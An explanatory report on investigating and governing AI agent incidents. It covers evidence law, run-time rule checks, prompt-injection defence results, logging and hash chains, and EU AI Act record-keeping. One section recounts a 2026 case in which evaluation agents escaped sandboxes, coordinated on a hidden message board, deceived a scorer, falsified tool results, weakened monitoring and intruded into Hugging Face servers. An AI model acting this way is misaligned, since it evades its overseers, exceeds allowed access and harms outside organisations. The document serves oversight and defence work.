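Some of the METR and Redwood team's findings might be easier to defend in court than others. An expert could defend the reconstructed times fairly easily, because the team checked them against exact times that OpenAI supplied for 20 actions. The conclusion that the attackers mainly wanted to learn about the scorer would be much harder to defend, because it relied heavily on AI agents whose work the team could check only in part. Opposing lawyers would also point out that some transcripts contained false entries, so any entry that mattered to the case might need support from Hugging Face's own logs.

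In August 2025, the American judiciary published for comment a draft Rule 707, which would hold machine-generated evidence to the standard for expert testimony even when no expert presents it. Without such a rule, a party might avoid questions about an AI analyst's reliability by submitting the AI's output without an expert witness.

English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. The Post Office relied on its Horizon accounting system to prosecute hundreds of branch managers for losses that may never have existed. A defendant who cannot see a system's fault records will struggle to challenge the presumption. Even when every component of a language model works as intended, the model can give a wrong answer.

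Air-accident law also separates safety investigations from lawsuits. American courts may not admit the NTSB's report on the probable cause of a crash in a claim for damages, although they can use the facts its investigators collected. This makes it easier for companies to cooperate. A similar rule for AI would reduce the conflict METR described between reporting frankly and keeping developers willing to share. But injured people would then need their own experts and access to the evidence.

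The EU's new Product Liability Directive will give some of them that access. It covers software, including AI, that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. If a person presents a plausible claim for injury or damage, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. The directive protects individuals, so it would not have helped a company like Hugging Face. But a developer could lose a case brought by an injured customer because it no longer has the logs.

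## Can rules built into the system replace investigation?

Investigators arrive after the damage, and they depend on records that a developer may have lost or refuse to share. Stopping a harmful action before it happens would be better. Several companies now propose software that checks what an AI agent is about to do and blocks the action if it breaks a rule. This is a form of governance by design, whose merits legal scholars were debating long before anyone applied it to agents.

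### Code as regulation

The best-known early argument is in Lessig's January 2000 essay, *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace*. He called the internet's software and hardware a regulator because they determine what people can do online, much as a law would. The internet's basic protocols move data without checking who sent it or what it contains, which made speech hard to censor and crime hard to police. Lessig warned that this could change because companies were already adding layers that identify people and rate content.

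Suppose a website may admit only adults. One system could confirm that a visitor is over 18 and reveal nothing else, while another could also reveal the visitor's name, address and citizenship. Both enforce the age limit, but only the first protects privacy. Lessig argued that the people who write the software will make this choice regardless, so the public has to decide whether it wants a say.

Governments had already begun to use technology in this way. Bamberger and Mulligan (2018), in *Public Law Norms for "Governance-by-Design"*, date the practice to the mid-1990s, when the US Congress required telecommunications networks to give law enforcement access to certain user information. In *Saving Governance-By-Design*, the same two scholars draw four warnings from later disputes:

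- Technical fixes are often too broad and adapt badly when circumstances change.
- They tend to serve one or a few values and leave out others, especially human rights.
- Regulators, legislators and courts often lack the expertise and the tools to oversee them.
- Companies and officials often settle the design in private, and the result then looks like a technical necessity and not a political choice.

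Mulligan and Bamberger would keep governance by design, but they ask designers to make their rules modest and easy to change, and to put human and public rights first. They also want regulators to have broad authority and technical expertise, and the public to take part in the decisions.

These warnings also apply to agents. If a company sends every refund above £200 to a human reviewer, customers with large claims wait longer, and they will probably never learn who chose the figure. In the investor email experiment, a rule against sending confidential data outside a company might also have stopped Kimi K2.5 from disclosing the surveillance in Myanmar, and technical analysis can't settle whether that would be a good result.

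### Rules about sequences of actions

An agent chooses its own steps, so it may combine two harmless actions into a harmful one. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, propose rules that take account of what the agent has done so far. Each rule is a function that the software evaluates before the agent acts:

π(*A*, *P*, *s*, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1

The number is the probability that the next action would break the rule. It can depend on four inputs:

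- *A* is the agent's identity, including its registered purpose, owner and risk class.
- *P* is its path, meaning the steps it has completed in this task.
- *s* is the action it proposes to take next.
- Σ is the state of the organisation, such as which agents have read which kinds of data.

Suppose a company lets its office assistant read client files and send email to outside addresses. Every file has a sensitivity level from 0 to 4. One of the rules in the paper scores an outside message by the highest level the agent has read so far, divided by the top level:

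1. The assistant reads a public price list (level 0). An email to an outside accountant would now score 0 ÷ 4 = 0, so it could go out.
2. The assistant reads a client's financial records (level 3). The rule covers only outside messages, so this step also scores 0.
3. The assistant proposes the same email to the accountant. It now scores 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75.

If the company has chosen to ask a person about anything above 0.5 and block anything above 0.9, the software holds the email for approval. The rule is crude, because it would also hold an email that only arranged a meeting. But it catches the sequence, which a check on either step alone could not do.

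When several agents work together, checking each agent's history separately can miss a breach. For example, a bank may have to keep its advisers' knowledge of a pending deal from its traders. If an advisory agent that has read about the deal delegates a task to a trading agent, the software can stop the delegation only if it keeps a shared record of what each agent has read.

Kaptein and colleagues combine the scores of all the rules into one:

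*v* = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)(1 − π₃)…

If a second rule gave the accountant email a score of 0.2 because the task had run for a long time, the total would rise from 0.75 to 1 − 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.8. Twenty rules that each give an action a score of only 0.05 combine to 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 0.64, so the company would hold the action even though each individual score was low. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge this problem. The formula also treats the rules as independent, so a file that triggers two rules is counted twice.

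The scores are not real probabilities yet, either. To turn 0.75 into a true probability, somebody would have to label many past runs as violations or not. The paper contains no experiments, and its example of a working system is a product from Kyvvu, where Kaptein and Khan work. That product uses the scores only as a rough measure of severity.

### Permissions, instructions and human approval

Most companies already use simpler controls. The table applies them to the client's records and the email:

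| Control | Effect in the example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the system prompt | The assistant is less likely to propose the email | Nothing stops it if it misreads the instruction or follows a planted one |
| Permissions | The company must allow both actions or ban one of them altogether | They ignore what the agent did earlier |
| Content filter | It catches an account number in the email | It may miss a summary of the same records |
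| Human approval | A reviewer can stop the email | The reviewer may not know what the assistant has read, or may approve without looking |
| Rule about the path | It holds the email only after the assistant has read the records | It covers only sequences that somebody thought of |

Permissions have another gap when one agent passes work to another, because ordinary access software often checks only the last agent in the chain. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes that an agent should be able to use only the permissions that every person and agent in the chain holds. This would prevent an employee who lacks access to the payroll from seeing it through an agent that has access.

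Human approval is not a complete answer, because the number of requests soon becomes unmanageable. If 200 agents each ask for approval 30 times a day and a reviewer spends one minute on each request, the company needs more than 12 people working full-time. Reviewers under that pressure will tend to approve everything. Anthropic's finding that experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer actions one by one is consistent with this. Kaptein and colleagues therefore treat approval as a step that a rule can require when the agent's path looks risky, with the relevant history shown to the reviewer.

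### What the tests have measured

The best figures concern prompt injection. Progent is a system that checks every tool call against fixed rules about which tools an agent may use and with what inputs. Its developers tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office-style tasks in which some of the material contains planted instructions. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) gives their results for an agent running on GPT-4o:

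| Measure | Without Progent | With Progent |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeed | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| Tasks completed, no attack | 79.4% | 76.3% |
| Tasks completed, under attack | 54.0% | 61.3% |

The last two rows matter because, as *ActGov* (2026) points out, a system that blocked everything would also stop nearly all attacks. Progent reduces the number of tasks completed by about three in every hundred when nobody is attacking and increases it by about seven when somebody is. If an operator counted only completed tasks, Progent would be worth using only if at least about 30% of tasks were under attack, which is probably far more than most offices face. The case for Progent therefore depends on how much harm the attacks would do. A low attack success rate on a benchmark is also weak evidence of how well the system would resist an attacker who has studied the rules and looks for harmful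 actions that they permit.

Rules can make an agent more useful. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that fixed checks before each action raised task success, because some of the forbidden actions would have silently changed records and made the task impossible to finish. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) found that agents under attack did better with rules than without them, because a message explaining the refusal let the model try something else. Each check added about 0.04 seconds, or less than 2.5%, to the time a request took.

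Rules can score well on a test and still be wrong. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) reports that its rules cut unsafe actions to zero, but the researchers had drawn those rules from the same labels they used to grade the test. They then wrote a second set by hand without looking at the labels, and unsafe actions stayed at zero. Because the same group wrote both sets, the researchers conclude only that the software enforces the rules it receives, not that the rules are correct.

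More ambitious designs have less evidence behind them. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) describes AgentBound, which checks three sources before each action: the permissions the owner has delegated, the owner's rules of conduct for the agent, and the website's description of what the action does. If they lead to different verdicts, AgentBound applies the strictest. For example, if an advertising agent has permission to launch a campaign but its owner's rules call for review, the launch is held until a person reviews it. AgentBound then issues a signed receipt that identifies the version of every rule it applied, so an outsider can reproduce the decision later.

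Kaul and colleagues have published no results for AgentBound, and they exclude prompt injection from its scope. Two of the three work at eBay, which has an interest in how much control websites have over visiting agents. Tallam, who works at the company Kamiwaza, has tested only the core of his own design. That core made each decision in a few millionths of a second and limited delegated permissions correctly in every trial, but nobody has tested the whole system with a live agent.

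### The claim that accountability can become impossible

A receipt can show which rule let an action through, but people may still disagree about who should answer for the result. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, argue that for some groups of people and agents the question has no satisfactory answer. They ask that a fair division of responsibility meet four conditions:

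- Only those who helped cause the outcome bear any responsibility.
- Nobody bears more than they were in a position to foresee.
- At least one member of the group bears a meaningful share.
- The shares add up to the whole.

They then score each AI agent on how often it acts without human approval and on how far it forms its beliefs independently of people, and multiply the two scores. Where people and agents form a feedback loop, each reacting to the others, no member's share of responsibility can exceed one minus the lowest of these products. If the lowest product in a loop of three is 0.7, each member can bear at most 30% of the responsibility, so at least 10% is assigned to no one. Some responsibility goes unassigned in any loop of three whose lowest product exceeds two-thirds.

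According to the theorem, more auditing cannot close the gap if the agents stay as autonomous as they are. The organisation has to reduce their autonomy, leave some responsibility unassigned, or blame someone for more than they caused or could foresee. The problem does not arise if people review the agents' work and the agents do not adapt to the reviews. Tibebu and Shemtaga checked the theorem on 3,000 randomly generated groups, which, as they note, confirms that the model is consistent but not that it describes real organisations.

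The result depends mainly on the second condition, which the law does not always accept. Under strict liability, a company can owe damages for harm that it could not have foreseen in detail, and courts can make each of several wrongdoers liable for the whole harm. Tibebu and Shemtaga themselves cite this rule on shared harm as a model for handling such cases. Their result is better understood as a limit on dividing blame between individuals than as proof that nobody can be held responsible for what agents do.

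### The warnings before July 19

Some people would put prevention first and rely on strong barriers. Kaptein and colleagues think nobody can foresee everything an agent might do, so they would check each action as it comes. METR wants independent investigators to establish why barriers and checks failed. OpenAI's record before it discovered the Hugging Face intrusion can be used to test these ideas.

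OpenAI had barriers, namely the sandboxes and the internal package store. It also had monitoring, and its staff saw signs of trouble several times, as OpenAI sets out in its technical report:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | A team noticed an agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | The report mentions no halt |
| June 27 | An alert led responders to agents that were using the package store as a message board and as a way to reach other systems | On-call staff advised that the evaluation need not stop |
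| July 5 | After the store failed, responders found that an intruder had gained administrator-level control of it | They took it offline, preserved its contents, cancelled the agents' credentials and began to block the known routes |
| July 7 | The rebuilt store was running | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations |
| July 17 | Hugging Face had announced an intrusion the day before | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |

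The agents reached the internet again just after midnight UTC on July 8, within about a day of the restart. They first ran commands on a Hugging Face server on July 11, two weeks after the June 27 alert.

Sabin (2026) writes in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. On June 27 the monitoring worked and the responders described the agents' behaviour correctly, but the company let it continue. By July 5, the leaders in charge of incident response still did not know that the message board existed or understand why communication between agents mattered. Their staff repaired the software, but the agents had already looked for a way out and could be expected to do so again.

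The on-call staff had reason to expect alerts that looked like attacks, because the evaluation required agents to attack software. But OpenAI concedes that it could have responded faster to some early signals, and Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the company had known about the internet access since late May.

Checks on each action might have done better than the barriers. OpenAI later ran a sample of the agents' runs through "auto-review", a product safeguard in which a second model examines risky tool calls. It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. In preliminary tests, attempts to compromise infrastructure fell more than 100-fold when OpenAI added its production harness and system prompt.

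The system prompt may have produced much of this improvement, even though it is only an instruction and so enforces nothing by Kaptein and colleagues' standard. OpenAI has not published separate figures for the prompt and the harness. Even a hundredfold reduction may not be enough when agents share what they find. It would have cut the roughly 700 agents that joined the attack to about seven, and a single agent found the first working credentials. OpenAI also could not have left all the safeguards on, because the test was meant to show what the models could do without them.

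The July agents also undermine one of the assumptions behind run-time rules. In March 2026, Kaptein and colleagues thought it reasonable to assume that current agents do not plan ways around the system that governs them. That July, hundreds of agents worked together to deceive a scorer that they only believed to exist. Rules about individual actions are also less reliable when an agent writes a program and runs it as one step, because the checker may be unable to detect the actions inside the program.

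The record suggests that someone could be held accountable. People chose to disable the safeguards, to let the evaluation continue on June 27 and to resume testing on July 7. An investigator can ask each of them what they knew at the time.

### Turning findings into new rules

OpenAI's plan of action shows how an investigation can lead to changes in design. Several of the measures answer a particular finding:

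| Finding | Change |
|---|---|
| Agents reached the internet through a shared internal service | Two independent layers of network isolation, and tighter limits on shared services |
| Research runs lacked the monitoring that OpenAI used elsewhere | Models that read the chain of thought during training and evaluations of its most advanced models |
| Staff saw the behaviour on June 27 but let it continue | Staff who cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false should pause the activity |
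| Leaders did not know about the message board | Unauthorised coordination between agents becomes a trigger for escalation, with named teams responsible |
| Training had rewarded cheating | Reward models that penalise misaligned behaviour, and thresholds for intervening during training |

The 30-minute rule may be the most important change, because somebody now needs a reason to let an evaluation continue, whereas on June 27 somebody needed a reason to stop it. If most severe alerts turn out to be false alarms, researchers will lose a lot of work to pauses and may press for a higher threshold.

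OpenAI says its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This claim is weaker than it sounds because staff had received an alert two weeks before the break-in. OpenAI also expanded the monitoring after studying this incident, so detecting it would not show that the monitoring would catch a different one. The monitoring also needs protection, because OpenAI's agents weakened it in two cases.

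An investigator can test a proposed rule with less work than a proposed change to a model. A rule of the kind Kaptein and colleagues describe always gives the same answer to the same inputs, so the investigator can apply it to old transcripts without running the agent again. If a new rule would have stopped the harmful run at its second step but also interrupted 300 of 10,000 ordinary runs, the operator can decide whether to accept interruptions in 3% of its work or narrow the rule. Kaptein and colleagues also recommend a trial in live use, in which the software records what it would have blocked but lets everything through. Neither test shows what an agent would do after a real refusal, and the July agents usually tried something else.

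Someone also has to check that the changes address the causes. METR wants outside investigators to do this, according to The Decoder, but OpenAI's agreement with METR and Redwood excluded how well its safeguards had worked. OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings and help identify improvements. The company's internal safety advisers and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board have overseen the rest. This arrangement is close to the private decision-making that Mulligan and Bamberger warned about.

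## What must a system record in advance, and at what cost?

Anyone checking whether OpenAI's changes worked will depend on records that somebody decided to keep beforehand. Forensic readiness, the part of governance by design that later investigation depends on, means preparing a system so that usable evidence exists if something goes wrong. Good records can help explain even the harms that no rule stopped because nobody foresaw them.

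Dehghantanha and Homayoun expect durable logs and traceable versions to help at nearly every stage of an investigation. They think adoption is the harder problem, because companies will routinely keep such records only if record-keeping is cheap and happens by default.

### A minimum record for one action

Suppose an agent that manages investments pays £5,000 out of a client's account. The table shows what the record of that payment should contain. It draws on the lists by Ezell and colleagues and Pustozerova and colleagues, and on *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026), which adds the agent's permissions and any human approvals.

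| What to record | Question that nobody can answer without it |
|---|---|
| Time | Did the agent pay before or after the client cancelled the request? |
| Identity and delegation | Which person or agent gave it the task? |
| Model version | Is the model under test the one that made the payment? |
| Settings | Does a replay use the original conditions? |
| Full context | Did the agent misread a correct document or follow a false one? |
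| Tool call and result | Did the agent ask for £5,000, or did the payment service turn £500 into £5,000? |
| Permissions | Had somebody allowed such payments, or did a check fail? |
| Approval | Did a person approve this payment, and what did they see? |
| Memory and files, before and after | Had somebody planted an instruction weeks earlier, and what else did the agent change? |

Pustozerova and colleagues also want the record to separate what an agent could do from what it did. For example, a company may have designed an agent to wait for approval, while its staff let it run freely. These lists come from expert judgement, and nobody has tested all the items one by one. Recording the context has the strongest support, since Chen and colleagues' attribution method did much worse without it.

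The entries also need to be linked. A log may show that a reviewer pressed "approve" at 14:02 and that £5,000 left the account at 14:03, without showing that the approval was for that payment. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a log can satisfy the duty under EU law to record events and still be useless as evidence of human oversight. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* adds that many failures come from the way people and agents divide their work, which a list of system events does not capture. A simple remedy is to number each proposed payment and store that number with the approval, along with the text the reviewer saw.

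### How a hash-chained log works

Unlike a hash taken after an incident, a hash-chained log protects each entry from the time the software writes it, because each new hash also covers the previous one:

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ)

Here *e*ᵢ is the new entry, *h*ᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash and H is a hash function such as SHA-256. Real hashes are too long to work out by hand, so suppose H multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the new entry and keeps the last two digits. An agent makes three payments, and the chain starts from 0:

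| Entry | Payment | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £20 | 7 × 0 + 20 = 20 | 20 |
| 2 | £45 | 7 × 20 + 45 = 185 | 85 |
| 3 | £30 | 7 × 85 + 30 = 625 | 25 |

If an employee later changes the second payment to £40, the second hash should be 80 and the third hash should be 90. The stored hashes are still 85 and 25, so anyone who checks the chain will find a mismatch starting at entry 2. Deleting the second payment would also cause a mismatch. With this simple function, it is easy to find a different amount that leaves every hash the same, such as £145 instead of £45. Finding one is practically impossible with SHA-256.

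An employee who controls the whole log can instead change the payment and recalculate every later hash, which produces a valid chain ending in 90. They could also delete the third payment, because the first two entries form a valid chain by themselves. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes safety software for AI agents that design genomes, acknowledges both weaknesses in its own log. An independent party can expose both kinds of tampering by keeping the latest hash and the number of entries. If the client's bank holds a note of "3 entries, 25", neither altered log will match it. Entries written since the last note remain unprotected, so the operator should send one often.

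A hash chain cannot detect an entry that was false when it was written, or a payment that was never logged. If the agent pays £450 and the software records £45, the hashes are the same as those in the table. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites a test in which researchers put 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that a harness keeps about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28. The July agents' falsified tool results would also pass the hash check if the false version entered the chain.

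*HANSARD* (2026) proposes independent recorders at the points where an agent calls a model, calls a tool, messages another agent, writes to memory or delegates a task. Each recorder numbers its entries, so if entry 43 follows entry 41, an investigator knows that entry 42 is missing. This works only for the routes that the recorders cover. A recorder on the official message channel would have missed the July agents' message board, though one on tool calls could have recorded the commands that posted the messages.

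An authentic record of one payment and a complete list of the agent's permissions can be enough to show that the agent broke a rule. To show that it never did, the operator needs independent records that would have revealed any forbidden payment, such as the bank's own statements.

### Version attestation

A log may be complete and still identify the model only by the name its provider reported. Version attestation would let an investigator verify which system produced a particular answer. Dehghantanha and Homayoun would have it cover the configuration, the state of the retrieval store and the serving software as well as the model. In principle it could work as follows:

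1. The provider computes a hash of the weights, settings and serving software, and publishes it with a date.
2. For each answer, the server signs a statement that contains this hash, the time, and hashes of the request and the answer.
3. The customer keeps the statement.
4. After an incident, the provider produces the archived model and software, and an investigator checks that they match the hash.

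Only parts of this exist today. Many providers report a version name and let customers choose a dated version, but customers cannot check which version actually ran. A version name also doesn't cover server faults, which degraded Anthropic's answers in 2025 without any change to the model. Developers can digitally sign a file of weights, which proves where the file came from but not that a particular server used it.

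The closest working example is probably Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles some AI requests from Apple's phones and computers. The device sends a request only to a server whose hardware can prove that it is running software Apple has listed publicly. But Apple built this to protect privacy and does not keep the requests, so a later investigator has no record linking a particular answer to a software version.

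Even full attestation would be of limited use if the provider had deleted the old model, because the hash would identify a system that nobody could run.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act contains the most explicit logging rules. Under Article 12, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) explains that Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the same minimum for companies that use the systems. Both duties cover only the logs that the provider or user company controls, and data-protection law can override the six-month minimum. Article 21 lets an authority demand the provider's logs if it gives reasons.

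None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, along with the other high-risk rules, to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. Agents change often, so they may not stay exempt for long, though somebody will have to decide whether a new model counts as a significant change.

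The Act also does not specify what most logs must contain. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, it sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified it. Logs for other systems must help people identify risks and monitor the system. Pustozerova and colleagues note that nothing specifically requires a record of tool calls, memory changes or delegation.

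Technical standards are supposed to fill this gap, but *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) finds that the official request for a logging standard doesn't specify what logs must contain either and only refers back to other texts. Two standards are in preparation. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that ISO/IEC 24970 provides the international technical basis and prEN 18229-1 adapts it to the AI Act. Companies that follow an officially recognised European standard are presumed to comply with the parts of the Act it covers.

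The international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft by June 2026, and public consultation on the European standard, prEN 18229-1, ended that August. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* page lists June 14, 2027 as the expected European publication date for the international standard, and its *prEN 18229-1* page lists May 30, 2027 for the European one. If both are published on time, companies will have about six months to adapt their software before the first duties begin.

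Many agents will fall outside these rules. The Act's high-risk list includes credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, but not investment advice, so the advisory firm's agent might have no logging duty under the Act. EU financial law requires investment firms to keep records of orders and many client communications for five years. Those records could show what the agent told a client but might not include the text it had read.

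*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* is too optimistic in concluding that regulators are converging on automatic, tamper-evident logs detailed enough to reconstruct a system's decisions. Article 12 of the EU AI Act does not mention tamper-evidence, and the Chinese texts cited alongside it are a governance framework and a set of security recommendations for OpenClaw.

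The 2026 amendment gave the Commission's AI Office the power to order a company to retain the data the Office needs to check compliance. This power covers only some systems, including those that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model. An order can stop further deletion but cannot recover logs that have already been deleted.

### The recorders in automated cars

Cars offer a precedent. UN Regulation No. 157, which took effect in 2021, requires a recorder in cars with automated lane-keeping. The recorder stores an entry when the system switches on or off, tells the driver to take over, begins an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision. Each entry has a date and a time to the nearest second, and an investigator must be able to tell which software version was running. The data must survive a serious crash, and the manufacturer must protect it against tampering.

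The recorder can be simple because its main purpose is to establish whether the driver or the system was in control. A note in the regulation suggests that 2,500 entries would cover about six months of driving. The list of events for an agent would be longer, because an investigator usually needs to know what the agent had read as well as what it did. A regulator could still require a fixed set of core entries, such as tool calls, approvals and changes of model or permissions.

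Recording data is also no help to an injured person who cannot get hold of it. The Tesla plaintiffs needed a hacker for that.

### What full records cost

Storage is usually a small part of the cost. Suppose a company's agents complete 50,000 runs a day, each containing 200,000 tokens. At about four characters per token, six months of text would take up roughly 7.3 terabytes. Keeping it in cloud storage at two cents per gigabyte a month would cost about $150 a month.

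Storage costs more if the harness saves the whole context window at every step, because each window repeats most of the one before. In a run of 100 steps whose window grows steadily to 200,000 tokens, the windows together contain about 10 million tokens, 50 times as many as the final window. At that ratio, storage would cost about $7,300 a month. The harness can instead save only what it adds or removes at each step. Similarly, Pustozerova and colleagues would store just a version number for most outside data, and a full copy only if the data has no versions or the agent can change it.

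The loss of privacy is a more serious problem. A context window may hold a medical letter, a password or an email from someone who never agreed to deal with an AI system. EU data-protection law requires companies to collect only the personal data they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. The chance that a conversation will later help an investigator is a weak reason to keep every conversation indefinitely.

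A large store of logs also attracts thieves. In January 2025, the security firm Wiz found that anyone on the internet could access a database belonging to the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It held more than a million log entries, including chat histories and secret keys. Pustozerova and colleagues list authentication tokens, which work like temporary passwords, among the things to record. It would be safer to store a hash of each token, because investigators could still identify which token the agent used, but a thief could not use the hash to log in.

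Developers also have trade secrets to protect, such as system prompts and full chains of thought. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that an attacker might cause an incident at a competitor so that the mandatory report reveals confidential information. They therefore distinguish the evidence a company keeps from the smaller part it discloses.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a hash-chained log that encrypts the contents of each event by default. The operator can reveal one event to an investigator, who can check that it belongs to the chain without reading the others. A design like this could also make it easier to delete personal data, which would break an ordinary hash chain. If each entry has its own key, the operator can destroy that key to make the entry unreadable without breaking the chain.

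Some customers want their provider to keep none of their data. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that OpenAI and Anthropic offered zero-retention agreements to approved business customers. These agreements reduce the damage if someone steals data from the provider, but after an incident the customer's own logs may be the only record. Ezell and colleagues suggest strict eligibility rules for such agreements. A provider could also require these customers to keep their own logs for a minimum period.

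### The dispute over ChatGPT's logs

The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, and other news organisations brought similar cases. They wanted users' conversations as evidence that ChatGPT reproduced their articles. OpenAI normally erased deleted chats within 30 days, and the news organisations argued that people who had used ChatGPT to get around a paywall might be especially likely to delete their chats.

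On May 13, 2025, a judge ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered ordinary ChatGPT accounts, including chats users had deleted themselves, and many business customers. It did not affect customers with zero-retention agreements, because OpenAI held no logs for them. OpenAI objected that complying would break its promises to users who had nothing to do with the lawsuit, but a second judge upheld the order in June.

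The parties later agreed to end OpenAI's general duty to save new conversations as of September 26, 2025, although OpenAI had to keep what it had already saved. The court then ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and a second judge upheld the order in January 2026. OpenAI argued that nearly all of these conversations were irrelevant to the case.

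Both sides had a good argument. The plaintiffs could not know which conversations mattered before they saw them, and deletion is permanent. But the sample covered December 2022 to November 2024, before the preservation order, so more than four months of saving almost everything may have added little to that sample. Setting aside a random sample of new conversations in May 2025 would probably have given about as good a measure of how often ChatGPT reproduced articles, with much less harm to privacy.

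### Possible compromises

A sample is much less useful for investigating one incident. If an operator keeps 1% of its agents' runs at random, there is a 99% chance that it has not kept the run that caused the harm. The main alternatives each give up something different:

| Compromise | What an investigator can still get | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Short default retention, extended after an incident | Everything, if somebody notices in time | It fails when the discovery is late |
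| Longer retention for risky uses | Everything about those uses | Harm may come from a use that seemed safe |
| Random sample | How common a behaviour is | It will usually miss a particular run |
| Summaries of groups, as in Clio | Patterns across many conversations | They cannot reconstruct a single case |
| Encrypted logs, with an outside party holding the keys | Everything, with that party's agreement | Someone could steal the keys or refuse to release them |
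| Short text retention, but a longer record of actions | What the agent did, when and with which version | What the agent read may be gone |

Ezell and colleagues favour keeping logs for a short time by default, with the operator extending that period if an incident needs investigation. They point to Anthropic's 2025 terms, under which the company kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage rules. They would also have operators keep logs longer from the start when an agent helps with financial decisions or has access to shopping accounts.

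A 30-day limit is a reasonable default for ordinary chats but too short for many agents. The Australian government learned of the June break-in at its Medicare portal only in September. One of the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 dated from January, so the evidence could have been deleted even under a six-month limit. Pustozerova and colleagues raise the same concern about attackers who gradually corrupt an agent's memory.

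For agents, it is probably best to keep the full text for a few months and a short record of every action for two years or more. At 500 bytes per step, the company with 50,000 runs a day, each of 100 steps, would collect about 1.8 terabytes of action records in two years, which would cost about $37 a month to store. Even these records could reveal whom a client had been paying, so access would need limits. If they included a hash of each message, a client who had kept an exact copy of the agent's advice could prove that it was genuine, even after the operator had deleted the original.
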